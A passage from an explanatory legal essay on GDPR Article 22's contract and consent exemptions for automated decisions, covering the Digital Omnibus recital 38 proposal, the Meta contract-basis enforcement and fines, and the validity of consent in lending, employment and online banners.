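
On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to settle this question in companies' favour. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft of 21 May, shows the Commission's wording alongside the governments' changes.

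The Commission wanted to replace Article 22's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that decisions "may be" fully automated "only where" an exemption applies. It also wanted to widen the contract exemption so that it applied "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

The first change matters less than it may seem, because a rule that lets software decide only in certain cases forbids the same things as a ban with exemptions for those cases. The change might even have ended the old argument over whether Article 22 is a ban or a right. The loss of protection would come from how courts interpret the rule. Courts read exceptions to a right narrowly, and a company could argue that they need not read the conditions of a permission the same way.

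The wider contract exemption removes the strict reading altogether. Under the proposal's new recital 38, the fact that a human could make a decision does not stop a company from automating it. If several automated solutions are equally effective, the company should use the least intrusive one. Marta's bank would compare its software options with each other but would not have to compare them with the loan officer.

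The member states' governments negotiate in the Council of the EU, where a different country holds the presidency every six months and drafts the compromises. The governments were wary at first. On 10 February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor delivered a joint opinion on the package. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the two bodies objected to a narrower definition of personal data, the most disputed part of the GDPR changes. Ten days later, the Council of the EU issued its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft for a meeting on 27 February. EDRi welcomed the draft in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), noting that it appeared to drop both the change to the "architecture" of Article 22 and the new definition.

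The April draft brought back the looser test, this time in recital 38, and the May draft kept it there. The May draft also restored the words "shall have the right not to be subject" and moved the exemptions into the same paragraph as the right. The governments kept the substance of recital 38 as the Commission had proposed it.

A fourth draft followed in June. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), an explanatory note by the presidency dated 11 June, records no changes to recital 38 or to the amendment of Article 22. Under pressure from governments that doubted whether the text simplified enough, the presidency listed 17 simplifications to the rules on personal data and cookies, none of which concerns automated decisions. The presidency may have regarded recital 38 as a mere clarification, or it may have preferred not to draw attention to it.

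*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the governments' ambassadors examined a compromise on 7 October without adopting it, and approved a revised text two weeks later. The 179-page mandate, document 14756/26, reached delegations on 22 October. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany had wanted an impact assessment first.

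The late changes that Rijo describes concern trade secrets and a Commission report on whether the obligations are proportionate for small companies. In describing the mandate, White discusses the definition of personal data, AI training, biometric verification, cookies and incident reports, but does not mention Article 22. Judging by these changes to other provisions, Recital 38 probably remains as it was in June.

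Members of the European Parliament, which has yet to agree its own position, have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores the amendments by their effect on privacy, ranks the Greens highest, followed by the Social Democrats and the Left. Rijo reports that the privacy organisation noyb judged 248 amendments from the conservative European People's Party, the largest group, to be harmful to privacy. These figures cover the whole package, so they show each group's general attitude to privacy but are weak evidence of how Parliament will vote on the contract exemption.

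### The arguments over the change

The Commission's stated reason is legal certainty, which is a reasonable concern. Today, whether a lender may refuse applicants automatically depends on which reading in the table above is correct, and a lender that guesses wrong risks a heavy fine. Employers and insurers with many applicants face the same risk, and large companies can afford to litigate more easily than small ones.

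The change would also remove the difficulty with Article 22(3). If an automated decision can be necessary even when a person could be involved, a company can rely on the exemption and employ people to review contested decisions without contradicting itself.

Supporters can add that the strict reading may not help people like Marta much. A bank that cannot use the contract exemption can still avoid hiring loan officers by asking every applicant to tick a consent box, or by having an employee approve the refusals with little review. The contract and consent exemptions carry the same safeguards, so Marta would lose no formal right if the bank relied on the contract instead of her consent.

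The opponents, including EDRi, argue that asking whether a human could make the decision separates companies that need software from those that merely prefer it. Without that test, the contract exemption would cover all four decisions in the table, including the refusal at the bank with 40 applications a day. The decision would still have to be connected to a contract, but a refusal to sign one always is.

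The rule on less intrusive software would not make up for this. It applies only when the options are "equally effective", and the bank knows far better than anyone else how effective its software is. If a model that analyses Marta's account statements predicts defaults slightly better than one that uses only her income, the two are not equally effective, so the bank may use the more intrusive one.

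The European Trade Union Institute's study of the Uber drivers suggested that the change also matters beyond lending. A driver has a contract with the platform for as long as he works, so the platform can connect almost any decision about him with performing that contract. A driver who loses his account also loses his income that day, whereas Marta can apply to another bank.

The two sides also disagree about whether the change is only a clarification, which it would be if "necessary" already had the loose meaning. The Court's judgment in the Meta case makes that hard to believe, since its test for the neighbouring provision considers whether less intrusive alternatives exist. The presidency acknowledged in its June note that the lack of an impact assessment had made the negotiations harder. Nobody has estimated, for example, how many decisions now taken by people would become fully automated.

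Legal certainty is a weaker argument for this change than it looks, because legislators could write a stricter rule that is just as clear. They could let software approve applications on its own but require a person to review each refusal, or they could set a number of applications above which automation counts as necessary. The Commission chose the version that also saves companies the most money, which is a legitimate aim but separate from legal certainty.

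### Can a recital change the result?

Opponents of the Commission's proposal might be reassured that the governments moved the looser test into a recital. Supporters of reform have complained about similar moves. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) observes that what remains of several GDPR reforms has largely moved into recitals and guidance from the European Data Protection Board.

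The Court of Justice has consistently held, for instance in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), that nobody can rely on a recital to depart from a law's provisions or to interpret them in a way that clearly contradicts their wording. A recital can help where the wording is open, and "necessary" is a very open term. The Court used recital 71 this way in the SCHUFA case.

Recital 38 would therefore probably influence national courts. A judge choosing between the readings would find in it the legislators' own view on the main point in dispute. The judge could reject that view, but would need a good reason.

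The current exemption applies if "the decision" is necessary for the contract. In the governments' May draft, it applies if "such processing" is necessary, meaning solely automated processing. The new wording makes it harder to argue that a bank must only show that it needed to make a decision, by whatever means. It also brings the exemption closer to Article 6(1)(b), which requires the processing to be necessary, and so to the test from the Meta case. If this wording becomes law, the article will support a stricter test than it does now, while recital 38 supports a looser one. A judge who sees a contradiction between them has to follow the article.

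The drafters may not have intended this. A judge could also reconcile the two by asking whether the service needs some automated process, and ignoring the theoretical possibility that a human could decide. Recital 38 would then rule out only the extreme version of the strict reading, which already fits badly with Article 22(3). The bank with 40 applications a day would still have to explain why it cannot use software to approve applications and people to refuse them, rather than simply citing the recital.

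The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is another obstacle for companies. Article 8 makes data protection a fundamental right, and the Court of Justice generally accepts limits on it only as far as they are strictly necessary. Legislators cannot change that standard with a recital, or even an article, in an ordinary regulation. But the Court would consider the whole arrangement, including the right to a human reviewer, and might well find it sufficient.

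The recital would probably have its strongest effect before any case reached the Court. The Court held in *Deutsche Wohnen* in December 2023 that regulators can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach. A bank that automates its refusals because a recital in an EU law describes this as acceptable has a good argument that it was not negligent. A regulator could still order the bank to stop, but the case would be hard and would achieve little, and regulators have so far avoided the question of necessity even when the law left them free to decide it.

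Companies may also try to apply the recital to past conduct, arguing that because its stated purpose is to clarify, it describes what the law meant all along. Uber would have an interest in making this argument. The argument should fail, because the legislators of 2026 or 2027 are not a reliable guide to what those of 2016 intended, and the Court decides what the older text means.

If Parliament and the governments move the Commission's phrase back into the article, most of this uncertainty would disappear. Courts would then have to accept that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could make it, unless the Court of Justice found the provision incompatible with the Charter.

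## Can a company create the exemption through its own terms of service?

Under the contract exemption, even a court that reads "necessary" strictly has to ask whether the decision is necessary for the contract, and a company with millions of customers writes that contract alone. If Marta's bank promises "instant automated lending" in its terms, it can argue that the contract requires software to decide.

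No published Article 22 decision seems to have settled this question. The best evidence comes from a case about Meta, which used the terms of service of Facebook and Instagram to justify personalised advertising. The case concerns Article 6(1)(b) of the GDPR, the general contract ground, rather than Article 22, but the two have parallel wording. Both require the company to show that something is necessary for a contract with the person.

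### The new terms

Until 2018 Meta relied on its users' consent as the legal basis for processing their data. The GDPR made consent much less convenient for companies, because people must be free to refuse it and can withdraw it at any time. Shortly before the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, Meta told users that it would instead treat most of its data processing, including personalised advertising, as necessary for its contract with them.

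To support this, Meta rewrote Facebook's terms. The new terms began by describing the service, which included a personalised experience and advertisements for things that might interest the user, and then stated that the company had to collect and use personal data to provide it. According to *C002 Meta Ireland Limited*, the privacy organisation noyb's page on its case against Facebook, Meta's position was that the processing rested on a contract because the company had described it in an introduction added to the terms.

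Facebook users had to accept the terms to keep using the service. Fortune (2018) quoted Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded noyb, comparing this to a North Korean election. He said Facebook had blocked the accounts of people who did not agree, so they could only accept the terms or delete their accounts.

The change of legal basis took away some of the users' rights. People can withdraw consent and can object to processing based on a company's legitimate interests, but neither right applies when the processing is necessary for a contract. Users who disliked the processing therefore mostly had to leave. They did keep the important right to object to direct marketing, which later became part of the case against Meta.

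### The complaints

On the GDPR's first day, noyb filed four complaints over what it called "forced consent", against Google's Android in France, Instagram in Belgium, WhatsApp in Hamburg and Facebook in Austria. The three against Meta's services went to Ireland, because Meta has its European headquarters there and the GDPR puts the authority in the country of a company's main EU base in charge of cross-border cases.

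The French authority kept the Google complaint because it found that Google had no such base in the EU at the time. Google relied on consent, and after eight months, in January 2019, the authority fined it €50 million because its users had too little information to consent validly. The final decisions on Facebook and Instagram took four years and seven months. The difference is partly due to Ireland's workload and the procedure for cross-border cases, but the French authority also did not have to decide whether a contract could replace consent.

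noyb argued that Meta was still asking for consent and had only renamed it. In the Facebook complaint, which noyb (2020) published in German and English, it listed the privacy policy and terms that the user had to accept. It added that an analysis of the groups and people the user interacted with would inevitably reveal political opinions and religious beliefs. This was a serious problem for Meta, because the GDPR's rules on sensitive data contain no general exception for contracts. Even a valid contract ground would not have covered that part of the processing.

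### Why the Irish regulator accepted the contract

The Irish Data Protection Commission circulated its draft decision on Facebook to the other European authorities in October 2021. It found that Meta had not told users clearly which data it used for which purpose and on what legal basis, and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million. But it rejected the complaint about forced consent, reasoning that it did not matter whether users had consented freely because Meta had not tried to rely on consent. It also found that the GDPR did not in principle prevent Meta from relying on the contract.

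This view is more defensible than it may look. The GDPR does not rank its legal grounds, so a company need not ask for consent if another ground applies. The Commission thought that a personalised service paid for by personalised advertising was central to the bargain people make when they join Facebook, and most users probably do know that advertising pays for it. The Commission also doubted that a data protection authority should decide the essence of a private contract. If an authority can decide that Facebook is really a messaging service with advertisements attached, it can redefine other companies' products too.

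Meta's argument was similar. It maintained that every user sees a different Facebook, and that selecting advertisements for each user is as much a part of that as selecting posts. Meta could also cite a separate case that Schrems had brought against Facebook in Vienna, where a regional court and then an appeal court accepted the contract basis in 2020. Austria's Supreme Court had doubts and referred the question to the Court of Justice in 2021.

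But Meta also had warnings. In 2014, the regulators' joint working party wrote that the contract ground did not suit profiling people's tastes from their clicks. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), took the same view of behavioural advertising in its 2019 guidelines. The Irish Commission correctly noted that such guidelines do not bind it.

### How the other regulators overruled it

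Authorities from ten countries objected to each of the Irish drafts, according to a notice on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website. The Irish regulator and its counterparts could not agree, so the Board had to settle the dispute. On 5 December 2022 it adopted Binding Decisions 3/2022 on Facebook and 4/2022 on Instagram. It announced them the next day, along with a third decision, on WhatsApp (EDPB, 2022).

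The Board held that personalised advertising was not necessary for the contract. It considered the contract's purpose from an ordinary user's point of view and concluded that people mainly use Facebook to communicate with others. Meta could run such a service with advertisements that were not based on a profile of each user.

The Board's second argument was that Meta's terms described personalised advertising but did not oblige Meta to provide it to users. A user had no claim against Meta for badly targeted advertisements. Any duty Meta had to target advertisements was to the advertisers who paid for targeting.

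Its third argument relied on the right to object to direct marketing, which people can exercise at any time without giving a reason. If a customer can stop a type of processing while the contract continues, the company can hardly need that processing to perform the contract.

The Board also worried about other companies. If a use of data became necessary because a contract described it, any business could make nearly any use lawful by adding a paragraph to its terms. Andrea Jelinek, who chaired the Board, said the advertising was "not necessary for the performance of an alleged contract". The word "alleged" leaves open whether clicking the button created a valid contract.

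The Irish Data Protection Commission had to adopt this result, and its Facebook decision (2023) notes that the Board had directed changes to some of the regulator's positions. Both final decisions are dated 31 December 2022, according to the regulator's page *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* (2022). SCL's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines Meta Ireland nearly €400 million* (2023) reports that the regulator fined Meta €390 million, with €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram, and ordered it to comply within three months.

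The Commission did resist one of the Board's instructions, which was to open a new investigation into how the two platforms use personal data, including sensitive data. The Law Society of Ireland's *Meta fined €390 million over GDPR breaches* (2023) reports that the Commission announced it would challenge the instruction in court. The EU's General Court dismissed the challenge in January 2025.

noyb had its own difficulties in court. It took the Belgian authority, where it had filed the Instagram complaint, to Belgium's Market Court, but noyb records that the court dismissed the action in February 2024. The court regarded the letter noyb was contesting as mere information and not as a decision that anyone could challenge.

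### How the fines compare with the revenue

Meta stopped relying on the contract as its basis for personalised advertising on 5 April 2023, after four years and ten months (1,776 days). The fines come to about €220,000 for each of those days.

Meta's annual reports break down revenue by the advertiser's address. In the four full years of this period, revenue from Europe was $16.8 billion in 2019, $20.3 billion in 2020, $29.1 billion in 2021 and $26.7 billion in 2022, a total of about $93 billion, or $64 million a day. The fines, roughly $410 million at the exchange rate of the time, were 0.44% of that total. The total includes countries outside the EU, such as Turkey and Russia, but leaves out seven months of 2018 and three months of 2023.

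It is fairer to Meta to compare the fines with the extra revenue from users who would have refused consent than with total revenue, because Meta would have earned much of that total anyway. Many users would have consented if asked properly, and Meta could have shown the others less personalised advertisements. On these numbers, Meta gained more than it was fined if the extra revenue was more than about 0.44% of its European total.

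Meta probably gained more by relying on its terms of service than it lost in fines. In 2021 Apple began to require iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps. Meta's finance chief, David Wehner, estimated in February 2022 that Apple's changes would cost the company about $10 billion that year. Europe brought in 23% of Meta's revenue in 2022, so its share of the loss would be about $2.3 billion in that year alone, more than five times the fines. This is a rough comparison, since Apple's prompt covers different data from Facebook's terms and leaves out people without iPhones. But it suggests how much revenue a company can lose when it actually asks users for permission.

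The Irish regulator attributed only €110 million of the €390 million in fines to the invalid contract basis, €60 million for Facebook and €50 million for Instagram. The other €280 million was for Meta informing users badly, which the regulator had objected to from the start. A company in Meta's position could have avoided most of the fines by describing the same processing more clearly.

The Board had asked the Irish regulator to consider whether it could estimate Meta's financial gain from the breach, and the regulator concluded that it could not. The GDPR would have allowed a much larger fine, since 4% of Meta's worldwide revenue in 2021 was about $4.7 billion.

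### Legitimate interests, then a subscription

In April 2023, Meta switched to legitimate interests, the legal ground that Budapest Bank had used. Users could object, but Meta did not go back to asking for their consent. Whitaker, a lawyer at Mills & Reeve, reports that the switch worried several authorities and that Norway's authority urged the Irish regulator to ban the practice temporarily.

This second basis lasted about seven months. In July 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on necessity in the Meta case and also held that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect personalised advertising without their consent. That month Norway's authority imposed a temporary ban, with a fine of one million kroner a day. The ban covered personalised advertising based on either contract or legitimate interests. In October the Board extended it to the whole European Economic Area.

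From November 2023, Meta let users choose between consenting to personalised advertising and paying for a version without advertisements, which cost €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 on a phone. Meta relied on the Court's remark that a platform might offer users who refuse consent an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Selling Facebook without personalised advertising also weakens Meta's earlier argument that the service is impossible without it.

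Under this "consent or pay" model, Meta no longer decides on its own what is necessary, but it still sets the fee for refusing. The Board wrote in April 2024 that large platforms would in most cases not obtain valid consent by offering only these two options. Meta challenged the opinion, and the General Court found the challenge inadmissible a year later.

By then the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, also applied. Since March 2024 it has required these platforms to obtain consent before combining personal data across their services. It allows a few of the GDPR's other grounds, such as legal obligations, but not contract or legitimate interests, the two grounds that Meta had used in turn from 2018 to 2023.

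On 23 April 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the Act, fined Meta €200 million over consent or pay. It found that people who refused had no equivalent version of the service that used less of their data. The fine covers March 2024 until November 2024, when Meta cut its prices and added a free option with advertisements that were less personalised. Meta challenged the decision in court. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta had committed to offering users a choice between sharing all their data and sharing less of it, starting in January 2026.

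Austria's Supreme Court ended Schrems's case in his favour in late 2025. In February 2026, in a case brought by WhatsApp, the Court of Justice held that a company can challenge a binding decision of the Board directly in the EU courts. This ruling makes it easier for Meta to contest decisions 3/2022 and 4/2022.

### The company that writes the contract

Meta's argument required it to show that its use of data was necessary under the GDPR for a contract that Meta itself had written. It could therefore change what counted as necessary by rewriting the terms, without changing how it used the data. Users had no part in drafting the terms and no realistic way to negotiate them.

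Consumer law does not reliably prevent this. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a court can strike out a term that is unfair to a consumer, but it cannot review terms that define the main subject matter of the contract if they are in plain language. A company that succeeds in presenting its data use as part of the product may therefore escape that review too. Meta's terms might have failed the plain-language condition, given how badly it had informed users.

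Marta's bank could try the same method with Article 22. If its terms merely mention automatic decisions, the attempt would probably fail under the Board's reasoning in the Facebook case, because the terms would describe the bank's own process and not something it owes her. A better-advised bank could promise to answer every application within 60 seconds and to pay the applicant €20 if it is late. The bank would then owe Marta an answer within a time limit that she could enforce and no loan officer could meet.

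The Board's second argument would not work against that clause. A regulator would have to rely on the first and find that Marta came for a loan and that the speed is an extra. The Irish regulator was reluctant to make that kind of judgement about a private contract in Facebook's case. It is also harder to make here, because some of the bank's customers do choose it for its speed, whereas presumably few people joined Facebook for the advertisements.

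## Is explicit consent a real choice?

A bank that doubts whether its automated refusals are "necessary" for a contract can try the consent exemption instead, which does not require it to show that it needed software. Marta's bank could add a checkbox to its application form labelled "I agree that a computer will decide on my application".

### What the box has to look like

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of what a person wants. The European Data Protection Board explains each of these words in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020).

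Consent is specific if the person can accept or reject each purpose separately. In one of the Board's examples, a retailer uses a single request to ask customers for consent to send them marketing emails and to share their details with sister companies, so the consent is not valid for either purpose. Marta's bank would therefore need one box for automated decisions and a separate one for any advertising.

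For Marta's consent to be informed, she needs to know who will use her data, what type of data they will use, for what purpose, and that she can withdraw her consent. If the bank wants to rely on Article 22(2)(c), it must also tell her about the automated decision. If several companies want to rely on the same consent, the request must name all of them, so ticking a box on the bank's form would not cover a credit agency that the form leaves out. The bank cannot give this information only in its general terms and conditions, and an average person must be able to understand it.

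Consent is unambiguous only if the person does something to express it. The Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box does not qualify.

Article 22 also requires the consent to be explicit, so the person must expressly state it. The Board accepts a signed statement, or a web page with "yes" and "no" boxes beside a statement of consent. It does not accept a sentence that only confirms that the person knows about the processing, so "I understand that the bank uses automated systems" would not be enough.

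The right to withdraw consent helps Marta very little. The software refuses her within seconds, and withdrawing afterwards does not make the decision unlawful. Withdrawal is more useful to someone assessed by software every day, such as a credit card customer whose limit changes.

### When the customer has no alternative

Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether consent is "freely given". Under Article 7(4), anyone assessing this must take "utmost account" of whether the company made a contract conditional on consent to processing that the contract does not need. Under Recital 43, such consent is presumed not to be free, and the Board expects exceptions to be very rare.

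Suppose the bank turns away every applicant who leaves the box empty. If the automated decision is necessary for the loan contract, the contract exemption already covers it, and the Board considers consent the wrong legal basis. If the decision is not necessary, the bank has made the loan conditional on consent it did not need, and the presumption applies. A compulsory box therefore gains the bank almost nothing. The consent exemption adds something only if Marta can leave the box empty and still get a decision, so the bank has to employ people who can make one.

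The GDPR's definition of "processing" covers anything a company does with personal data, including deciding by software. The bank would therefore have a weak argument if it claimed that Article 7(4) is about the data and not the method, on the grounds that a loan officer would need to know Marta's income too.

The bank also cannot tell Marta to apply elsewhere if she wants to deal with a person. The Board rejects that argument because her freedom would then depend on what competitors offer, and the bank would have to keep checking that they still offered it. The bank itself has to provide a "genuinely equivalent" alternative.

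It is less clear whether a decision after two days is equivalent to one after 60 seconds. In Kloza, Drechsler and colleagues' *If it ain’t broke, don’t fix it*, a collection of proposals for improving the GDPR, Arian Birth discusses a similar rule in the Digital Markets Act. It requires large platforms to offer a less personalised version to users who refuse consent, and that version may be worse only where this is a technical consequence of using less data. Birth would add the same duty to Article 7 of the GDPR. By analogy, the bank could make Marta wait, because a person needs time to read her file, but it could not charge her a higher interest rate. The Board does say that consent is not free if a bank raises its fees for customers who refuse to let third parties use their payment details for marketing.

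The Board allows some incentives. A fashion retailer may stop sending personalised discounts to a customer who withdraws consent, provided that she still gets the general ones. But if an app stops working properly after a user withdraws consent to unnecessary data collection, the consent was never valid.

Companies can also make refusing consent a nuisance. In *Orange România* (2020), a phone company had stored copies of its customers' identity documents and relied on their consent. The Court of Justice held that consent is invalid if the contract could mislead customers into thinking they cannot sign without consenting, or if the company requires those who refuse to fill in an extra form. A bank that let applicants deal with a loan officer only if they downloaded and mailed a request would probably fail this test.

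### Workers and public authorities

Recital 43 also warns against relying on consent where one side is clearly more powerful, especially where that side is a public authority. The Board applies the same reasoning to work. It thinks employees and job applicants are unlikely to be able to refuse an employer's request without fearing the consequences, so it considers consent "problematic" as a basis for most of what employers do with personal data.

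This is a strong presumption rather than a ban, because employees can consent if refusing has no adverse consequences at all. In the Board's example, a film crew is working in an office, and employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere for the day. An employer that wants job applicants to consent to automated screening would have to give those who refuse the same chance of an interview, and prove that it had done so. Few employers are likely to find that worthwhile.

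The Board adds that unequal power can make consent invalid in other relationships, so a platform would gain little by calling its drivers self-employed. According to Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, the Dutch regulator did not state in its announcement whether Uber invoked any of the exemptions. Consent would have been a poor choice of exemption, because a driver who depends on the app for income can hardly refuse.

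Dominant companies face a milder version of this rule when they ask customers for consent. In the 2023 Meta case, the Court of Justice held that a company can obtain valid consent despite its dominant position, but that this position is relevant to whether the consent is free, and that the company must prove that it is.

### The Italian reputation rating

In published cases, companies have rarely relied on consent to justify an automated decision. The best-known judgment on the subject concerns Mevaluate, an Italian association with a web platform that rated people's reputations. Members uploaded documents such as criminal records and tax certificates, consultants checked them, and an algorithm turned the results into a rating from Z-Z-Z-0-0 (worst) to A-A-A-100-100 (best).

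The Italian data protection authority prohibited the system in November 2016. In 2018 a court in Rome lifted the ban for members because they had consented. The court considered doubts about the formula irrelevant, reasoning that the market would decide whether the ratings were any good.

Italy's highest court, the Corte di Cassazione (2021), overturned that judgment. It held that the market's opinion of the ratings was irrelevant to whether the members' consent was valid. It also held that joining a platform does not count as accepting its algorithm if members cannot find out the algorithm's "executive scheme" (the steps it follows) and the factors it takes into account. The court sent the case back to Rome.

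This judgment is indirect authority on Article 22, because the judges applied Italy's older privacy code and assessed the rating itself, not a refusal by someone who had relied on it. That code's information requirement closely resembles the GDPR's, so the reasoning probably carries over.

Galli (2023), in *Rating reputazionale e diritto alla spiegazione*, explains that when the Rome court reconsidered the case in June 2022, it found that Mevaluate had told its members which facts mattered more than others, but not how the algorithm reached a result. In October 2023 the Corte di Cassazione overturned this decision too, ruling in the association's favour. It held that an applicant must be able to understand the algorithm as a reliable procedure, described in detail and without ambiguity, but does not need to know the mathematics or be able to predict the rating.

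Galli thinks this test is sensible and that Mevaluate failed it. Its rules gave recent events more weight than old ones without specifying whether age was in months or years, and they ranked civil wrongs by "gravity" without defining the term. Members also did not know how Mevaluate set its weights. Galli gives an invented example in which an offence against the person has a value of 10 and a weight of 5, while an offence against public decency has a value of 5 and a weight of 10. Both would add 50 to the calculation, and no member could have known this before consenting. In *Autodeterminazione informativa e trattamento algoritmico dei dati personali*, Rapisarda (2023) also interprets the transparency requirement differently from the Court.

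The Court never decided whether the consent was free, although two of Mevaluate's clauses gave reason to doubt it. One made members include a term in their own contracts requiring the other party to consent to the publication of documents about its reputation. The other penalised members who supplied untrue information and then withdrew consent to the publication of a negative profile. Under the GDPR, people must be able to withdraw consent without detriment, so such a penalty would be hard to defend.

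Galli adds that Mevaluate may not have needed consent to calculate the ratings. A member who orders a rating has a contract for one, and the association cannot deliver it without processing the member's data. Only publishing the rating would then need consent. This is a reasonable reading of the law, but it weakens the 2021 judgment considerably, because an association that relied on the contract would avoid the question of whether its members had validly consented.

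### Consent as a regulator's remedy

Consent has come up in a more recent Austrian case even though no company has claimed it. In October 2023, a man applied through an agent to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. Within a minute he received an email welcoming him as a new customer and another refusing him because of his credit rating. The rating came from the Austrian credit agency KSV1870.

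Neither company argued that he had consented. KSV1870 said that it only supplied information and made no decision. The supplier argued that the refusal did not affect him significantly because he had found another contract. That contract was more expensive. The supplier also said that it received up to 10,000 applications a month and could not have people assess them all.

In September 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), held that KSV1870 had violated Article 22 by calculating the score automatically and passing it on. The authority dismissed the Article 22 complaint against the supplier, but found that both companies had failed to inform the man properly. It also immediately prohibited KSV1870 from calculating such scores about him for automated decisions unless he consents. According to noyb (2025), which represented him, the decision was not final and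 an appeal was likely.

The order covers one person, but other credit agencies will want to know whether asking for consent would solve their problem. An agency has no direct contact with most of the people it scores, so it would have to rely on a consent box in the supplier's or the lender's form. If the supplier then refuses everyone who leaves the box empty, Article 7(4) again raises doubt about whether the consent is freely given.

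The order of items on the page matters too. In 2021 the same authority fined the company behind the jö Bonus Club, a loyalty scheme, €2 million. Conformally's *Austrian Data Protection Authority DSB Unser Ö-Bonus Club GmbH* reports that the consent request appeared above the explanation that the company would profile customers, so they consented before they had scrolled down to it. The case concerned customer profiles, not automated decisions, but a bank could easily make the same mistake.

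### What people do when a website asks them

People who consent online mostly do not read what they are consenting to. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, in *The biggest lie on the Internet* (2020), had 543 students at an American university sign up for a fictitious social network called NameDrop. At an average reading speed, the privacy policy would have taken about half an hour to read and the terms of service about 16 minutes. Almost three-quarters of the students skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it.

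Of the students, 97% agreed to the policy and 93% to the terms. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Nearly all of the students (98%) missed these clauses.

The study makes it hard to treat a click as evidence that someone has understood the terms. However, its participants were students signing up for a free service, who had little reason to be careful and are not a representative sample of the general population.

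The design of a consent notice also affects whether people agree to it. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) tested different cookie notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German shopping website. More people accepted tracking when the notice offered a simple yes or no than when they had to choose by category or company, and highlighting or preselecting the "accept" option had a large effect on their choices. The paper estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would allow third-party cookies if every option started switched off.

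*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined consent pop-ups from the five leading suppliers on 680 popular British websites. Only 11.8% met three minimum conditions: the user had to do something to consent, rejecting everything was as easy as accepting everything, and no optional boxes were already ticked. In a separate experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while showing detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but the direction of the effect fits the German results.

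In *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024) tested six cookie banner designs on 3,947 people in France. A banner that highlighted the "decline" option changed people's choices substantially, and the design they saw also influenced their later choices on neutral banners. In *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, Bouhoula and colleagues (2024) examined about 97,000 websites and concluded that 65.4% of those offering a way to reject cookies probably collected data even from users who rejected them.

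### From cookies to loans

All these researchers tested online terms or cookies. None tested what people do when a bank or an employer asks them to accept a decision made by software, so one can only guess how far the results apply there.

Marta would probably pay more attention than the students did. A €5,000 loan matters more to her than a cookie, she applies for one every few years, not several times an hour, and the explanation could fit in two sentences. The experiment used terms that take 16 minutes to read, so it is weak evidence about a box that takes ten seconds.

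She would also be under much more pressure to accept. A visitor who rejects cookies still sees the same website, whereas Marta may suspect that asking for a loan officer will delay her application or make her look difficult. Reading the form more carefully would not relieve that pressure. The findings about design seem most likely to carry over, because a bank can make one button bright and hide the other just as easily as an online shop can. Even if 95% of applicants tick the box, the page's design may be the only reason.

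The experiments also offer some evidence that strict legal conditions alone do not guarantee compliance. The GDPR's standard of consent already applied to cookies when Nouwens and colleagues found that about one pop-up in nine met the minimum requirements. Companies claimed consent anyway, and regulators had not stopped most of them. Banks would probably comply better, because they have more to lose than website owners and answer to more supervisors.

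### The case for keeping consent

The best argument for the exemption is that adults should be able to choose an automated decision. Some applicants want an answer the same day, and others expect a loan officer to be prejudiced against them. A ban without a consent exemption would make them accept a human decision for their own protection. People also value having a choice. Nišević, in *Profiling Consumers Through Big Data Analytics*, cites a 2011 EU survey in which 74% of respondents wanted to be able to give or refuse consent before companies collected or used their data for online profiling.

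That survey answer supports a right to refuse as much as a right to accept. The autonomy argument therefore justifies relying on consent only where refusing is a practical option, which is roughly what Article 7(4) requires. It also implies that the bank should keep its loan officers, so that applicants can refuse an automated decision.

The opposite complaint, that these conditions make the exemption nearly useless, is partly right. A company that has to run a full human alternative saves less money by automating, and an employer can hardly use the exemption at all. But the exemption still works for the applicants whom the autonomy argument is about, those who could have had a person decide and preferred software. It fails mainly when a company wants to replace people entirely, which leaves customers with no alternative to choose.

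Julien Rossi, another contributor to Kloza and colleagues' collection, doubts that people lose much by consenting. Someone who consents can still demand a human reviewer under Article 22(3), which in Rossi's view largely cancels the exemption. That right helps Marta only if she knows about it and the reviewer looks at her case properly.

### Mostly avoided

Nišević names contract and consent as the main problematic exceptions in Article 22. In the published cases, though, companies seem to prefer almost any other argument over consent, as Foodinho, Meta, KSV1870 and Unsere Wasserkraft all did. Mevaluate relied on consent, but under the older Italian law.

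A company that can rely on either a contract or consent will choose the contract, because only consent requires it to offer an alternative to people who refuse, prove that each person agreed, and provide a way to withdraw.

Published cases are still weak evidence of what happens on application forms. A lender may have used a consent box for years without a complaint, and customers who remember ticking it are probably less likely to make one. The SCHUFA judgment and orders like the Austrian one may also push towards consent the credit agencies, which usually have no contract with the people they score. But lenders and employers will have even less reason to ask for consent if the governments' looser recital on contractual necessity becomes law.

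## Does a human signature take a decision outside the rule?

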